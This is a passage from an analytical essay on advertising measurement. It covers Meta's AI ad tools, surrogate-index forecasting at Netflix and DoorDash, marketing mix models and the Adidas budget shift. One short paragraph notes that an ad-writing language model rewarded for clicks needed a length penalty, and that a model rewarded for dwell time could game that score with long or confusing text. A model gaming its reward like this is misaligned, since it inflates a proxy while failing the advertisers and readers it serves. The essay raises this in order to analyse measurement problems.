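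Meta has also added ways for advertisers to describe their brand. The tool announced in June has a "brand memory" that learns a brand's tone from its existing ads, and advertisers can correct what it has learned. In October, Meta was testing a way for them to upload brand guidelines, according to Hutchinson's *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week* (2026). These features address the lack of control over tone that Jiang and colleagues acknowledged. They could make an ad sound like the brand, but that doesn't necessarily make people remember the brand.

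### Complaints about brand control

The best-known failure involved REI, an American outdoor retailer. In June 2026, one of its Instagram ads showed a bicycle with two sets of handlebars, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Alters REI Bike Ad, Causing Consumer Backlash* (2026). PPC Land reports that the image circulated for about a week. REI said Meta had automatically enrolled it in a personalisation tool that altered a supplier's photograph. REI has since opted out of the tool.

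In the AdLlama test, an advertiser had to select each text before anyone saw it, a safeguard the REI ad lacked. Advertisers who generate text through Meta's programming interface still have a similar safeguard. According to Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation, they have to switch the feature on, and by default Meta pauses a new ad that uses it until they have reviewed the suggestions. Other features are on by default. For example, from September 2025, Meta made automated choice of media the default for catalogue ads created through the same interface (Vettasseri, 2025, *Marketing API*).

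Some advertisers have trouble keeping these features off. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* summarises Business Insider interviews in which advertisers described bugs that turned the features on. A consultant also told Business Insider that Meta's suggestions for a pyjama brand had changed a pyjama dress into a shirt and trousers. Shopifreaks' *Meta Advantage+ is forcing unwanted AI creative on brands* reports that one agency spends several mornings a week checking the settings. It also quotes Meta's reply that advertisers who use full image generation can review the images before the ad runs, but one clothing brand disputes this. These are individual complaints, and nobody has published how often such errors occur among the millions of advertisers who use the tools.

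Even when the ads are accurate, constant changes make it harder to learn from them. Liz DeAngelis, a managing director at the agency Brainlabs, argues in *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked* (Rijo, 2026) that a brand normally learns by changing one thing, such as the opening line or the product picture, and using the result in its next campaign. If Meta keeps altering the ad, the brand may see better results without knowing why. She recommends trying the tools on a small part of a campaign with a clear comparison. Agencies have an interest in this argument because they earn money by making such decisions for clients. But it matters especially to brand advertisers, because a brand that does not know which version people saw cannot use a later survey to work out which message they remembered.

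### How to measure the effect on brands

A study by New York University and Emory University found that AI-generated ads had higher click-through rates than human-made ones. Kate Watts, who runs a branding agency, replies in *If AI Outperforms Us at Ads, Maybe Ads Weren’t the Point* that clicks are too narrow a measure of a brand's strength, and that ads optimised for immediate response start to look alike. Jiang and colleagues also say that future work should consider the diversity of ads. Watts gives no data, but her claim about sameness is testable. If every shoe shop's ads converge on the same successful phrases, people should find it harder to say which shop an ad was for.

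Meta's strongest recent evidence for its AI tools concerns revenue. PPC Land reports that Meta studied more than a million campaigns for a week in April 2026 and found that each dollar of advertising brought in $4.13 in sales, 25% more than in 2022. The study used the randomised method of Tadelis and colleagues. Meta credits improvements in AI, but the increase also reflects four years of changes in advertisers, prices and targeting. A week of sales is also little evidence of whether people remember the brand.

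None of these studies measured what people remembered or thought of a brand, although Meta could have done so in the AdLlama test. Detecting a one-percentage-point difference in ad recall, from a base of 20%, takes about 25,000 answers per group by the sample-size formula used earlier. Meta would have needed fewer than two answers per advertiser, since each group had more than 17,000 advertisers. The result would be an average over all the brands, so it would not identify the ones that AdLlama had harmed, but it would show whether ad recall fell as clicks rose.

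Training a model to write memorable ads would be much harder than testing one, because a reward model for recall would need survey results for a huge number of texts. At 200 answers per text, a million texts would require 200 million answers, over 130 times as many as the 819 vaccine experiments produced in total.

Meta could instead use its estimate of recall based on dwell time as the reward, but a language model could easily raise that estimate without improving recall by writing long or confusing text, which takes longer to read. AdLlama already needed a length penalty when it was rewarded for clicks, and a model rewarded for dwell time would probably need a much larger one.

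## Forecasting long-term effects from short-term measures: tests at Netflix and other platforms

Netflix wants people to still be subscribers next year, but it has to decide within weeks whether to keep a change to its recommendations. Other large platforms and brand advertisers face the same problem. The platforms try to solve it by forecasting the long-term effect from what people do in the first few days or weeks.

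A common method is the *surrogate index*, a forecast of the long-term outcome computed from several short-term measures. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, explain how to build one and when it gives the right answer. (Susan Athey is also the first author of the vaccine study.)

### Two datasets and three assumptions

Suppose the shoe shop wants to know how much a new ad will raise people's spending over the next year. It has records of what each past customer did in one fortnight and what they spent in the following year. The shop uses these records to calculate a surrogate index, which is the average yearly spending that goes with each pattern of early behaviour.

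The shop then runs an experiment. It shows the ad to a random half of a new audience, waits a fortnight, and looks up the index for each person's behaviour so far. Let *S* stand for the short-term measures, *X* for facts about the person from before the experiment, and *Y* for yearly spending. Then

*index(s, x) = average Y in the records among people with S = s and X = x*

*forecast effect = average index with the ad − average index without it*

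If the relationship is a straight line, the shop can multiply the change in each short-term measure by the yearly spending that goes with it, then add the results. Suppose each early visit goes with $2 of yearly spending and each newsletter sign-up with $10. An ad that brings five extra visits and one extra sign-up per 100 people is then forecast to add $20 of yearly spending per 100 people.

The forecast is right on average if three assumptions hold. In the table, *W* indicates whether a person got the ad, *P* indicates whether they belong to the experiment or the records, and ⊥ means "is independent of". *S*(1) and *S*(0) are a person's early behaviour with and without the ad, and *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are the corresponding values of *Y*.

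| Assumption | In symbols | Meaning for the shoe shop |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) given X, in the experiment | Who gets the ad has nothing to do with how they would behave. Random assignment guarantees this. |
| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y given S and X, in the experiment | Among people with the same early behaviour, those who got the ad later spend as much as those who did not. The short-term measures carry the ad's whole effect. |
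| Comparability | P ⊥ Y given S and X | The same early behaviour goes with the same later spending in both datasets. |

Surrogacy, the use of a short-term measure to forecast a long-term outcome, comes from medicine, where trials may track tumour size because survival takes too long to observe. In advertising, the forecast can miss part of an ad's effect if the ad works through something the advertiser did not measure, such as memory.

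The method can also fail when a hidden cause affects both the short-term measure and the long-term outcome. For example, people training for a marathon visit a shop's website often and buy many shoes, but an ad can persuade other people to visit without giving them the same need for shoes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden causes make forecasts too high. Johnson's team found this pattern in Google's display experiments, where the extra visits from ads were worth less than ordinary ones. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the method to data with hidden causes, but requires other assumptions.

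The shop can't test surrogacy or comparability with these two datasets, because neither contains both the ad and the yearly spending. To test them, it has to run at least one experiment for the full year.

### Forecasting nine years from eighteen months

Athey and colleagues had such data for a Californian job-training programme of the late 1980s, which followed people in four places for nine years. They treated Riverside, with 5,445 people, as the experiment and set aside its long-term results. They took the records from the 13,725 people in the other three places.

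| Estimate for Riverside | Rise in average employment, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Actual result over nine years | 6.4 |
| Simple average over the first 18 months | 11.7 |
| Surrogate index using the first 3 months | 1.1 |
| Surrogate index using the first 18 months | 6.1 |

Because the programme's effect faded, projecting the early gain forward unchanged would have given nearly double the true figure. The 18-month index accounted for the fading. Its standard error was also 35% smaller than that of the nine-year measurement, because the index excludes variation in later employment that early employment does not predict.

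The researchers could tell that 18 months was long enough, and three months too short, only because they had the nine-year results. The comparability assumption also failed a statistical test, although the gap was only about one percentage point. Without the surrogacy assumption, the 18-month data would have been consistent with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. The method's apparent precision therefore depends on an assumption that most users cannot check.

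Forecasts were less accurate in other trials. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared surrogate estimates with the results of nine long trials in development economics. The estimates tended to be too low.

### An ad that raises clicks and lowers sales

A forecast can also get the direction of an effect wrong. In what statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment raises a short-term measure that is associated with a better long-term outcome, yet makes that outcome worse.

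Suppose a million people see the shoe shop's plain ad and 10,000 click on it. The shop sells shoes to 5% of those who click and 1% of those who don't. It then shows another million people a teasing headline and gets 30,000 clicks. The extra 20,000 people click only out of curiosity. With the plain ad, 1% of them would have bought shoes, but the page disappoints them and none do.

| Invented figures | Plain ad | Teasing ad, forecast from clicks | Teasing ad, actual |
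|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Purchases by people who clicked | 500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Purchases by everyone else | 9,900 | 9,700 | 9,700 |
| Total purchases | 10,400 | 11,200 | 10,200 |

The shop expects 800 more sales and gets 200 fewer. Even with the teasing ad, people who click are more likely to buy than people who don't (1.7% against 1%), so rechecking the correlation between clicks and sales would not reveal the mistake. Surrogacy fails because the relationship between clicks and sales is different for the teasing ad than for the plain one.

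Athey and colleagues use clickbait ads to argue for combining several measures, such as clicks and time on the website. Suppose that half of the plain ad's clickers stay on the site and buy at a rate of 9%, that the other half leave at once and buy at 1%, and that the curious clickers all leave at once. A forecast using both measures predicts 10,400 sales for the teasing ad, the same as for the plain one. That is 200 too many, compared with 1,000 too many when the forecast uses clicks alone.

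### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

How often do short-term forecasts lead to the wrong decision in practice? Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked this at Netflix. Their 200 tests compared 1,098 new versions of its personalisation software with the existing ones. The long-term outcome was a daily measure for each member, averaged over 63 days. The forecast used only the first 14 days of the same measure:

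*forecast 63-day average = b₀ + b₁ × day 1 + b₂ × day 2 + … + b₁₄ × day 14*

To estimate the weights, the researchers used either the same members' behaviour before the test or data from a similar test. Both gave much the same results.

The 14-day forecast and the 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. If Netflix had launched every version with a significantly positive forecast, 79% of those launches would have had a significant gain at 63 days. The launches would have included 65% of all the versions with such a gain and none that were significantly harmful at 63 days.

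Shorter tests miss a third of the good versions, but Netflix can run more tests in the same time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it would need about 53% more experiments to make up the loss, while cutting tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. If Netflix has enough good ideas to test, it gains by deciding early.

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant and a rule that always answered "no significant effect" would have matched all of those. About 86.5% of the forecasts were not significant, which implies that at least 7.5% of the conclusions differed, slightly more than the 5% that the reported agreement allows. The two measurements also overlap, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. The lack of harmful launches is more reassuring, since a company wants to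 avoid those most.

Netflix has since used 123 past tests to choose a better proxy for its long-term goal, and has computed the new proxy for 257 tests, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025).

### Why platforms trust short-term results

The workshop that Sigerson and colleagues report on brought together 26 specialists, most of them from platforms such as Meta, Google, Netflix and Uber. Their typical problem was to use one week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change in a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users six months later.

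Most of the specialists did not regard reversals, in which a change helps at first but does harm later, as a common problem. Microsoft had looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other, and could not find one. At Pinterest, a change to badges raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later, so the early result exaggerated the gain but still supported the right decision. The specialists also thought the published literature makes reversals look more common than they are, because surprising results are more interesting to write about.

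Many of them also said that the short-run version of the goal itself is hard to beat. A company that wants more daily users in six months can look at daily users this week. This measure picks up the effect of a change whatever its cause, whereas a model built on clicks and likes misses any effect that doesn't pass through them. The short-run measure is also easy to explain, which matters because managers want to know why a forecast moved and stop trusting one that nobody can explain.

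The case for acting on early results is strong. A platform tests thousands of small changes a year, most early results have the same sign as the long-term effect, and a company that waited months for each result would test far fewer ideas. Even a biased forecast is useful if it leads to the same choice as the long-term result would.

The specialists listed three areas where reversals are more likely:

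- **Content quality.** Facebook switched off some of its quality rules for a random group of users, with the largest effect coming from the rules against clickbait and ad farms. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube showed fewer "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks and up after three months.
- **Heavy monetisation.** A game that pushes players to spend can earn more now and lose the players later.
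- **Pricing.** Airbnb found that a bias related to how far ahead guests book can give the short-run and long-run effects opposite signs.

Advertising comes close to all three. Software that rewrites ads to get clicks changes the quality of what people see, and Facebook and YouTube found reversals with changes of that kind. Google found that people who see poor ads learn to ignore later ones. The general rule that short-term and long-term effects seldom have opposite signs is therefore least reassuring for changes like AdLlama's.

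Many direct-response ads promote discounts, which can raise revenue now by selling stock that would have sold later at full price. *Measuring Opportunity Cost with Stock Lifetime Value* (Decrouez, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Zalando, a European fashion retailer that buys most of its stock before each season. Suppose a shop normally sells 20 pairs of shoes a week at $80, and a discount ad sells 40 pairs at $60. Revenue that week rises from $1,600 to $2,400. If the extra 20 pairs would have sold later at $80, the shop would have made $3,200 from the same 40 pairs without the discount. If they would have ended up in a clearance sale at $30, it would have made only $2,200, so the discount increased revenue. Zalando therefore forecasts the profit that its current stock will bring in by the end of its life, and subtracts the value of whatever a price test sells. For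 a single product, the forecast is off by about 15% on average.

Sigerson and colleagues say the short-run version of the goal also works poorly for rare purchases such as travel bookings, for new products, and where revenue and engagement conflict. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a case where a surrogate index did better. From the second month on, its estimates of the effect on 18-month revenue were indistinguishable from the actual figures, but targeting customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach.

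The workshop's conclusions come from people whose employers depend on short experiments. The participants also admit that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce. Companies tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the long experiments that exist are unrepresentative.

### Learning the relationship from past experiments

The specialists preferred to use experiments to learn how short-term measures relate to long-term effects. In ordinary records, people with more free time click more and stay longer, so the effect of free time can be mistaken for an effect of clicks. A company with 100 past experiments can instead check whether the changes that raised clicks most also raised long-term use most. Free time can't explain that pattern, because random assignment gives both groups in each experiment the same amount of it on average.

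Chance can still create a false link between clicks and long-run use. If the treatment group in one test contains a few more enthusiasts, both its clicks and its long-run use will look high. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the pattern appears even in fake experiments, where an analyst shuffles people between groups after the fact. One remedy is to measure clicks on one random half of the people in each test and long-run use on the other.

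Under Goodhart's law, even a short-term measure that has reliably predicted a long-term outcome can stop predicting it once teams try to raise that measure. If engagement after 7 days has predicted engagement after 60, a team can raise the 7-day figure by sending everyone a notification on day 7, without necessarily raising the 60-day figure.

In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) used 196 past experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to forecast effects on day 55 from effects up to day 20. For each new experiment, they found past ones whose early effects followed a similar course and fitted a line to those. This gave smaller errors than two methods that forecast the treatment and control groups' average outcomes and took the difference.

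Their data also cast doubt on the surrogate index, because treatment effects changed over time differently from the outcomes themselves. This should not happen if surrogacy and comparability both hold and the relationships are linear. The team had only group averages, so it could not test the original index, which needs data on each person.

### Scoring and blending proxies

A company with several candidate proxies also has to decide which one to trust. *PROXIMA* gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1:

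*score = 0.6 × (correlation + 1) ÷ 2 + 0.2 × A + 0.2 × (1 − F)*

The correlation is between the proxy's effects and the long-term effects across experiments. *A* is the share of experiments in which the two have the same sign. *F* is the share of user segments in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction from the overall long-term effect, so a proxy that works on average but moves the wrong way for new customers gets a lower score.

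The score is a sensible checklist, but the test of it was too easy. The 50 advertising experiments were random subsets of one trial in which the ads worked, so launching was right in all 50. In the video data, launching was right in 29 of 30 cases. Always launching would have matched the best proxies' 98.4% agreement with the right decision.

Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, ranked 69 candidate proxies using 262 real experiments at Zalando. The usual advice is to remove the shared chance errors described above before ranking, but Provenzano found that this can make the ranking worse. The observed link between a proxy and the goal has two parts:

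*observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of chance errors*

In Provenzano's example, the figure for proxy A is 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 and the figure for proxy B is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, where the second number in each sum comes from chance errors. Subtracting those errors cuts A's lead from 0.8 to 0.2, but the observed figures are as uncertain as before. Because the lead is a quarter as large, the company needs 16 times as many experiments to be equally sure that A is better.

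The uncorrected method works only if the proxies with larger shared errors are also the better ones, as they tended to be at Zalando. In simulations based on Zalando's data, it ranked a pair of proxies correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most thorough correction. Clickbait could produce the opposite pattern, because people who click may also buy more even if the ads that attract more clicks reduce sales. An advertiser would have to check which pattern holds in its own experiments before relying on the method.

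A company that can measure the goal, but only imprecisely, doesn't have to choose between it and the proxy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, combines them:

*blend = a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the goal*

The best value of *a* falls as the experiment grows, because larger experiments measure the goal more reliably. Fifteen tests at Netflix used clicks as the proxy and plays as the goal.

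| People in each group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

Clicks had this much weight because effects on clicks were closely related to effects on plays and about six times easier to detect. In simulations, relying on the proxy alone became riskier as experiments got larger. A large test can detect a tiny rise in clicks, so experimenters more often approve a change that does nothing for the goal.

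Chou's formula can also be applied to brand surveys. Suppose, as in the earlier example of 100 ads, that true brand lift varies between ads with a standard deviation of 4 points. The advertiser surveys 2,000 people per ad and knows each ad's CTR exactly. If both effects are measured in standard deviations and Chou's usual significance threshold applies, clicks would get 62% of the weight when the correlation between CTR and lift is 0.8, but only 7% when it is 0.1. An advertiser in Nielsen's position should therefore rely almost entirely on the survey, even though it is noisy.

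### What a brand advertiser lacks

None of these studies forecasts recall or attitude. The methods require a long-term outcome for each person and a collection of long experiments, and a brand advertiser usually has neither.

Netflix has data on every member for every day, while a brand survey asks each person one question once. To forecast recall after six months, the shoe shop would have to record people's early behaviour and then get the same people to answer a survey half a year later. Clicks would barely help because, at a CTR of 0.4%, only about four of every 1,000 people surveyed after seeing the ad once would have clicked. Dwell time can be recorded for everyone, and it helped Facebook to predict recall, but only within two days.

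An advertiser that ran four brand lift studies a year would need 49 years to match DoorDash's 196 experiments. Google or Meta could pool studies from many advertisers, but Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index works well only for experiments of the same kind, so what predicts recall for soup may not predict it for cars. Brand campaigns also tend to continue. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) distinguishes the lasting effect of a brief treatment, which most surrogate methods estimate, from the effect of a continuing one. Seeing an ad again next month can affect people in ways that no measure from this month could capture.

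If the goal is yearly sales, a shop with customer accounts does have an outcome for each person. But an index based on visits would miss whatever the ad does through memory. In the simplest case, without any background facts *X*, Athey and colleagues' formula for the missing part is

*missing effect = average of [direct effect × q(1 − q) ÷ p(1 − p)]*

The direct effect is the part of the ad's effect that does not pass through the early measures. Here *p* is the share of people who got the ad, and *q* is the same share among people with a given early behaviour. If half the people get the ad, and it raises the share who visit from 2% to 2.34%, *q* is 54% among visitors and almost exactly 50% among everyone else. The fraction is then above 0.99 for both groups, so the index misses almost all of the direct effect. An ad that leads to 100 extra sales through early visits and 300 through memory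 would have a forecast of about 100, so it would rank below an ad that leads to 150 through visits and none through memory.

Adding recall to the index would help, but it would bring back the hidden-cause problem. Existing customers are more likely both to say they remember an ad and to buy, so the index would count purchases they would have made anyway as effects of recall.

The shop could at least check its forecast once by keeping a holdout group for a full year. If 2% of people buy in a year and the ads raise this to 2.1%, it would need about 307,000 people in each group. Sigerson and colleagues recommend such tests even to companies that can run only a few, because a few are enough to reveal a badly wrong forecast, although building a new one would take far more.

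## Marketing mix models and the Adidas budget

Adidas sells many of its shoes through other companies' shops, which don't tell it what ads a buyer had seen, so it can't forecast sales from each customer's early behaviour the way a platform can. A *marketing mix model* avoids this problem by using only totals, usually weekly, for the company's sales and its spending on each kind of advertising. When Adidas built one, the results contradicted the click records that had guided its budget.

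### What Adidas told the industry in 2019

Simon Peel, then the company's global media director, described the contradiction at a 2019 conference of the IPA, the professional body for British advertising agencies. Adidas had relied on *last-click attribution*, a form of last-touch attribution that counts only clicks. If a runner sees a television ad for a shoe, searches for the shoe a week later and clicks on a search ad, the search ad gets all the credit for the sale and the television ad gets none. Digiday's *The Rundown* lists four attribution models that Adidas used, two from Google and one each from Adobe and Facebook.

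The Brandgym, a consultancy, gives Peel's main figures in its summary of an interview he gave to the magazine Marketing Week. Adidas put 77% of its budget into performance advertising, which was meant to bring people to its online shop, and 23% into brand advertising. Its mix model credited brand activity with 65% of sales across wholesale, its own shops and its website. First-time buyers brought in 60% of revenue, though Adidas had spent heavily on marketing to loyal customers. The company had no regular survey of what people thought of the brand, so nothing in its data would have shown the brand weakening. (Adloop's *Why you should care about Adidas’ mea culpa* gives the budget split as 73% and 27%.)

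Two other pieces of evidence did not depend on the model. A breakdown at Google AdWords, which Adloop says happened in Latin America, stopped the company's search ads, and neither traffic nor revenue fell. People who search for "Adidas" can click on the free link just below the ad. Peel's team also ran randomised tests of *retargeting*, which shows ads to people who have already visited a website. In the Marketing Architects podcast *Selling in Marketing Effectiveness with Simon Peel*, he says two years of tests found no extra sales. He doesn't say how large the tests were, and small ones often miss real effects on sales. Peel now sells advice on this subject, and the podcast's host is an agency that buys television ads.

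Adidas moved its budget towards 60% for brand and 40% for performance. It brought back television, outdoor and cinema ads, and planned three or four large campaigns a year to replace competing ones from each division. In 2016, Marketing Week's *Adidas compares TV to the fax machine* had reported that the company took a very different view of television. According to HispanicAd's *How the right data can help you to break out*, video and social media ads, including online ones, scored higher in the marketing mix model than they had in the attribution models.

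### How a mix model works

Chan and Perry, in *Challenges And Opportunities In Media Mix Modeling*, set out the usual equation. In words,

*sales in week t = base + Σ βₘ × fₘ(spending on channel m in week t and earlier weeks) + effects of price, season and so on + error*

The symbol Σ means the model adds up the channels' contributions, and βₘ sets how strongly channel *m* affects sales. The function *fₘ* carries part of each week's spending into later weeks, usually by the adstock rule, and makes each extra dollar in a week count for less than the one before.

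Suppose the shoe shop's sales, in thousands of dollars, follow

*sales = 100 + 4 × √(search spending) + 3 × √(brand stock)*

*brand stock = this week's brand spending + 0.64 × last week's brand stock*

The shop spends $9,000 a week on search ads and runs a single burst of brand ads for $25,000.

| Week | Brand spending | Brand stock | Sales from brand ads | Sales from search ads | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
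| 1 | 25 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 12 | 127.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 12 | 124.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 12 | 121.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 12 | 119.7 |

The brand ads eventually bring in $75,000 of sales, but only a fifth of that comes in the first week. In practice the shop would know only its spending and total sales. Fitting the model means adjusting the 100, the 4, the 3 and the 0.64 until the equation matches the sales figures as closely as possible.

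A marketing mix model doesn't need anyone to click. It can count a purchase in a physical shop three weeks after a television ad, provided that sales tend to rise after weeks with more television advertising. But it can still give the ad too little credit if the ad makes people search for the shoe. Spending on search ads then rises too, and a single equation containing both channels credits search with some of the sales the television ad caused. Chan and Perry warn against putting both channels into one equation for this reason.

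If performance ads produced the other 35% of Adidas's sales, brand ads sold about six times as much per euro. With the square-root curve from the example and no other differences, the best budget would be 92% brand. Adidas's 60% target therefore didn't follow from its headline figures alone, and it would be risky to use those figures to set a precise budget. Brand ads might run out of new people to reach much sooner than the square-root curve implies. And if the 65% includes sales to people who have liked Adidas since childhood, the company would not lose all of those sales by stopping this year's brand ads.

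### Where mix models go wrong

A modeller with three years of weekly data has 156 data points. Chan and Perry say a model often has 20 or more channels, each needing three or four parameters to describe its carryover and diminishing returns. Their rule of thumb is seven to ten data points per parameter, so a model with 20 channels would need 8 to 15 years of weekly data.

Companies also advertise more when they expect to sell more. Suppose the shop sells $100,000 of shoes in an ordinary week and $130,000 in a spring week, when people take up running again. It spends $10,000 on ads in ordinary weeks and $20,000 in spring weeks. Even if the ads do nothing, a model that ignores the season will estimate that each extra dollar of advertising brings in $3. Modellers add seasonal variables to reduce this bias, but they can't measure demand directly. The bias is especially bad for search ads because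 the shop pays for them only when people are already searching. *Bias Correction For Paid Search In Media Mix Modeling* (Chen, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a Google paper, corrects for this by adding the number of relevant searches to the model, so that it compares weeks with similar interest but different spending.

If the shop always spends the same amount on television as on outdoor posters, its data can't separate their effects. Suppose a dollar spent on each brings in $3 in total. The model fits equally well if it assigns $3 to television and nothing to posters, or $5 to television and −$2 to posters. *Ridge regression*, a common remedy, penalises large coefficients and would give $1.50 each. The data support this even split no better than the others, although it looks sensible. Airbnb had the same problem in its own model. *Hierarchical Clustering As a Solution to Multicollinearity*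 (2023) reports that coefficients often switch sign when channels are highly correlated, and proposes grouping variables to address this.

Slow brand effects are also hard to distinguish from ordinary growth. If an ad's effect fades by only 1% a week, a steady campaign raises sales gradually, much as ordinary growth would. A model with a time trend may attribute all of that growth to the trend, while a model without one may credit the ads with growth that came from a new fashion. If the shop has spent the same amount on its brand every week for years, the model counts the whole effect as baseline sales.

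Peel told Marketing Week that Adidas's rising brand investment had "correlated with our growth" (McIntyre, 2019, *Adidas goes big on brand, shorter on short-termism*). Any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate, so this doesn't show that the investment caused the growth. Adidas also had a successful partnership with Kanye West in those years, which would have helped sales regardless of the media budget.

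A marketing mix model can fit sales data well and still misestimate the effect of advertising, because season, price and distribution explain so much of the variation in sales. Chan and Perry built five plausible models from one American advertiser's data, changing details such as the seasonal variable or whether to include a trend. All five explained 98% or 99% of the variation in sales, but their predictions of sales at different budgets differed by up to 50%, and they implied different levels of spending on the advertiser's largest channel.

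### Calibration and the free tools

Experiments can rule out some of these rival models. In a *geo-experiment*, an advertiser changes its ads in some regions, leaves others alone and compares total sales, so it doesn't need to record who saw which ads. The modeller then *calibrates* the mix model by adjusting it so that its estimates are closer to the experiment's result.

Meridian, Google's free mix model, does this with Bayesian *priors*, which represent what the modeller believes before looking at the sales history. Suppose a geo-experiment estimates that brand ads return $2 of sales per dollar, with a standard error of $0.50, while the estimate from the sales history alone is $4, with a standard error of $1. The experiment's standard error is half as large, so its estimate gets four times the weight, and the combined estimate is $2.40.

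Meta's free tool, Robyn, instead uses ridge regression to generate many candidate models, then selects those with the best trade-offs between fitting the sales data, avoiding extreme results and matching experiments. In *Open-Source Media and Marketing Mix Modeling*, Runge and Pauwels (2026) find Robyn the easiest to use but warn that researchers have not yet studied this selection method rigorously. The user makes the final choice, and could pick a model because it supports next year's plan. Both companies sell the advertising that their tools evaluate, though Runge and Pauwels found no evidence that the tools are biased towards it.

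Google has been tying Meridian, its marketing mix model, more closely to experiments. In September, Malhotra (2026) announced in *Drive profitable growth with new data and measurement tools* that GeoX, Google's geo-experiment software, was available to everyone. According to PPC Land, GeoX can test stopping a channel's ads as well as increasing them, and Meridian suggests which channels would gain most from a test. Advertisers can also add brand signals to Meridian, such as the number of searches for the brand's name. This could help the model detect that a film is working before it produces sales. But it also brings back the problem of proxies, since searches caused by an ad may lead to fewer sales than ordinary searches.

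Calibration helps least with the slowest effects. In the example above, a four-week experiment would measure 59% of the sales from the brand ads, and a modeller who treated that as the full effect would undervalue the ads. A longer experiment costs more and picks up more noise. Runge and Pauwels note that none of the free tools they review models long-term effects flexibly.

This matters more as companies connect mix models to software that moves budgets. In *Models as Masters?*, a report for an industry measurement coalition, Williams and Watts (2026) point out that television data often arrives later than data from online platforms. A model that updates often may therefore have recent figures for search ads but only provisional ones for television. They worry that automated systems will then favour the channels that are quickest to measure, the fault Adidas built its mix model to correct.

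### Binet and Field, and the case against them

The 60:40 target came from Les Binet and Peter Field, two British advertising researchers. They argue that *sales activation*, such as a discount or a search ad, raises sales quickly but briefly, while brand advertising has smaller early effects that build up over years. A company that judges both after a month will keep moving money to activation, and its sales will look healthy until the brand weakens. Their 60% for brand is an average across many companies, and they don't present it as a fixed rule.

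Their best-known evidence, in *The Long and the Short of It* (2013), comes from 996 campaigns entered for the IPA's effectiveness awards. It compared the reported results of different kinds of campaign over different lengths of time, and found that brand campaigns had the advantage over longer periods.

Companies rarely enter their failures for awards, and this could distort the comparison. Suppose one brand campaign in ten makes $5 million and the rest lose $1 million each, while half of activation campaigns make $1 million and the rest break even. The average brand campaign loses $400,000 and the average activation campaign makes $500,000. If companies enter only the profitable ones, the judges see brand campaigns that made five times as much as the activation campaigns. Selection less easily explains why the two kinds would work at different speeds, so the evidence for that difference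 is stronger than the evidence for the 60:40 split. Television experiments that found large effects in later years also support the difference in speed.

Performance marketers can reasonably reply that anyone can defend a failed campaign by saying its benefits will come later, and the manager may have changed jobs by then. A failed search campaign at least produces a number that people can question. Clicks are also a better guide for some firms than for Adidas. Runge and Pauwels say that last-click results may come close to the true effect for a new or unknown brand, because few people would have found it without the ad. A new shoe shop that put 60% of its money into brand films might run out of cash before the films made people remember it.

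Peel heard a similar objection in his next job, at the healthcare company Haleon. Colleagues accepted the theory but asked him to prove it. He couldn't, because the company's records didn't separate brand spending from activation. His team had to relabel spending for more than a hundred brands in 90 markets before they could test anything. He recommends mix models for setting the budget, randomised tests for checking those models, and attribution for smaller choices, such as which version of an ad to run.

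### Companies that switched ads off

Airbnb cut its marketing sharply in 2020, when the pandemic stopped most travel, and much of the cut fell on performance ads. In February 2021 its chief executive Brian Chesky told investors that the company could take marketing down to zero and still have 95% of the previous year's traffic. A large change in spending normally helps a mix model estimate the effect of ads. But lockdowns, cheap rural stays and rivals' own cuts came at the same time, so the 95% isn't an estimate of that effect. Airbnb was also already famous, partly because of earlier advertising.

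eBay has cleaner evidence because it stopped search ads deliberately, in tests. HispanicAd reports that the ads had brought in very little additional traffic. Nike is a harder case. Creative Bloq's *3 lessons learned from Nike, adidas and their competitors* blames its decline partly on too much performance marketing, but Nike also damaged its relationships with retailers by concentrating on direct sales, and either mistake could have cost it customers.

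### Adidas after the speech

In its March 2021 plan, Adidas promised to spend €1 billion more on the brand in 2025 than in 2021, according to SGB Media. It still aimed to double online sales, to between €8 billion and €9 billion (Fortune, 2021). Peel says his team convinced some people, but "we didn't change the way that the company operated". He credits the later change to Bjørn Gulden, who joined from Puma as chief executive and put the brand and wholesale first.

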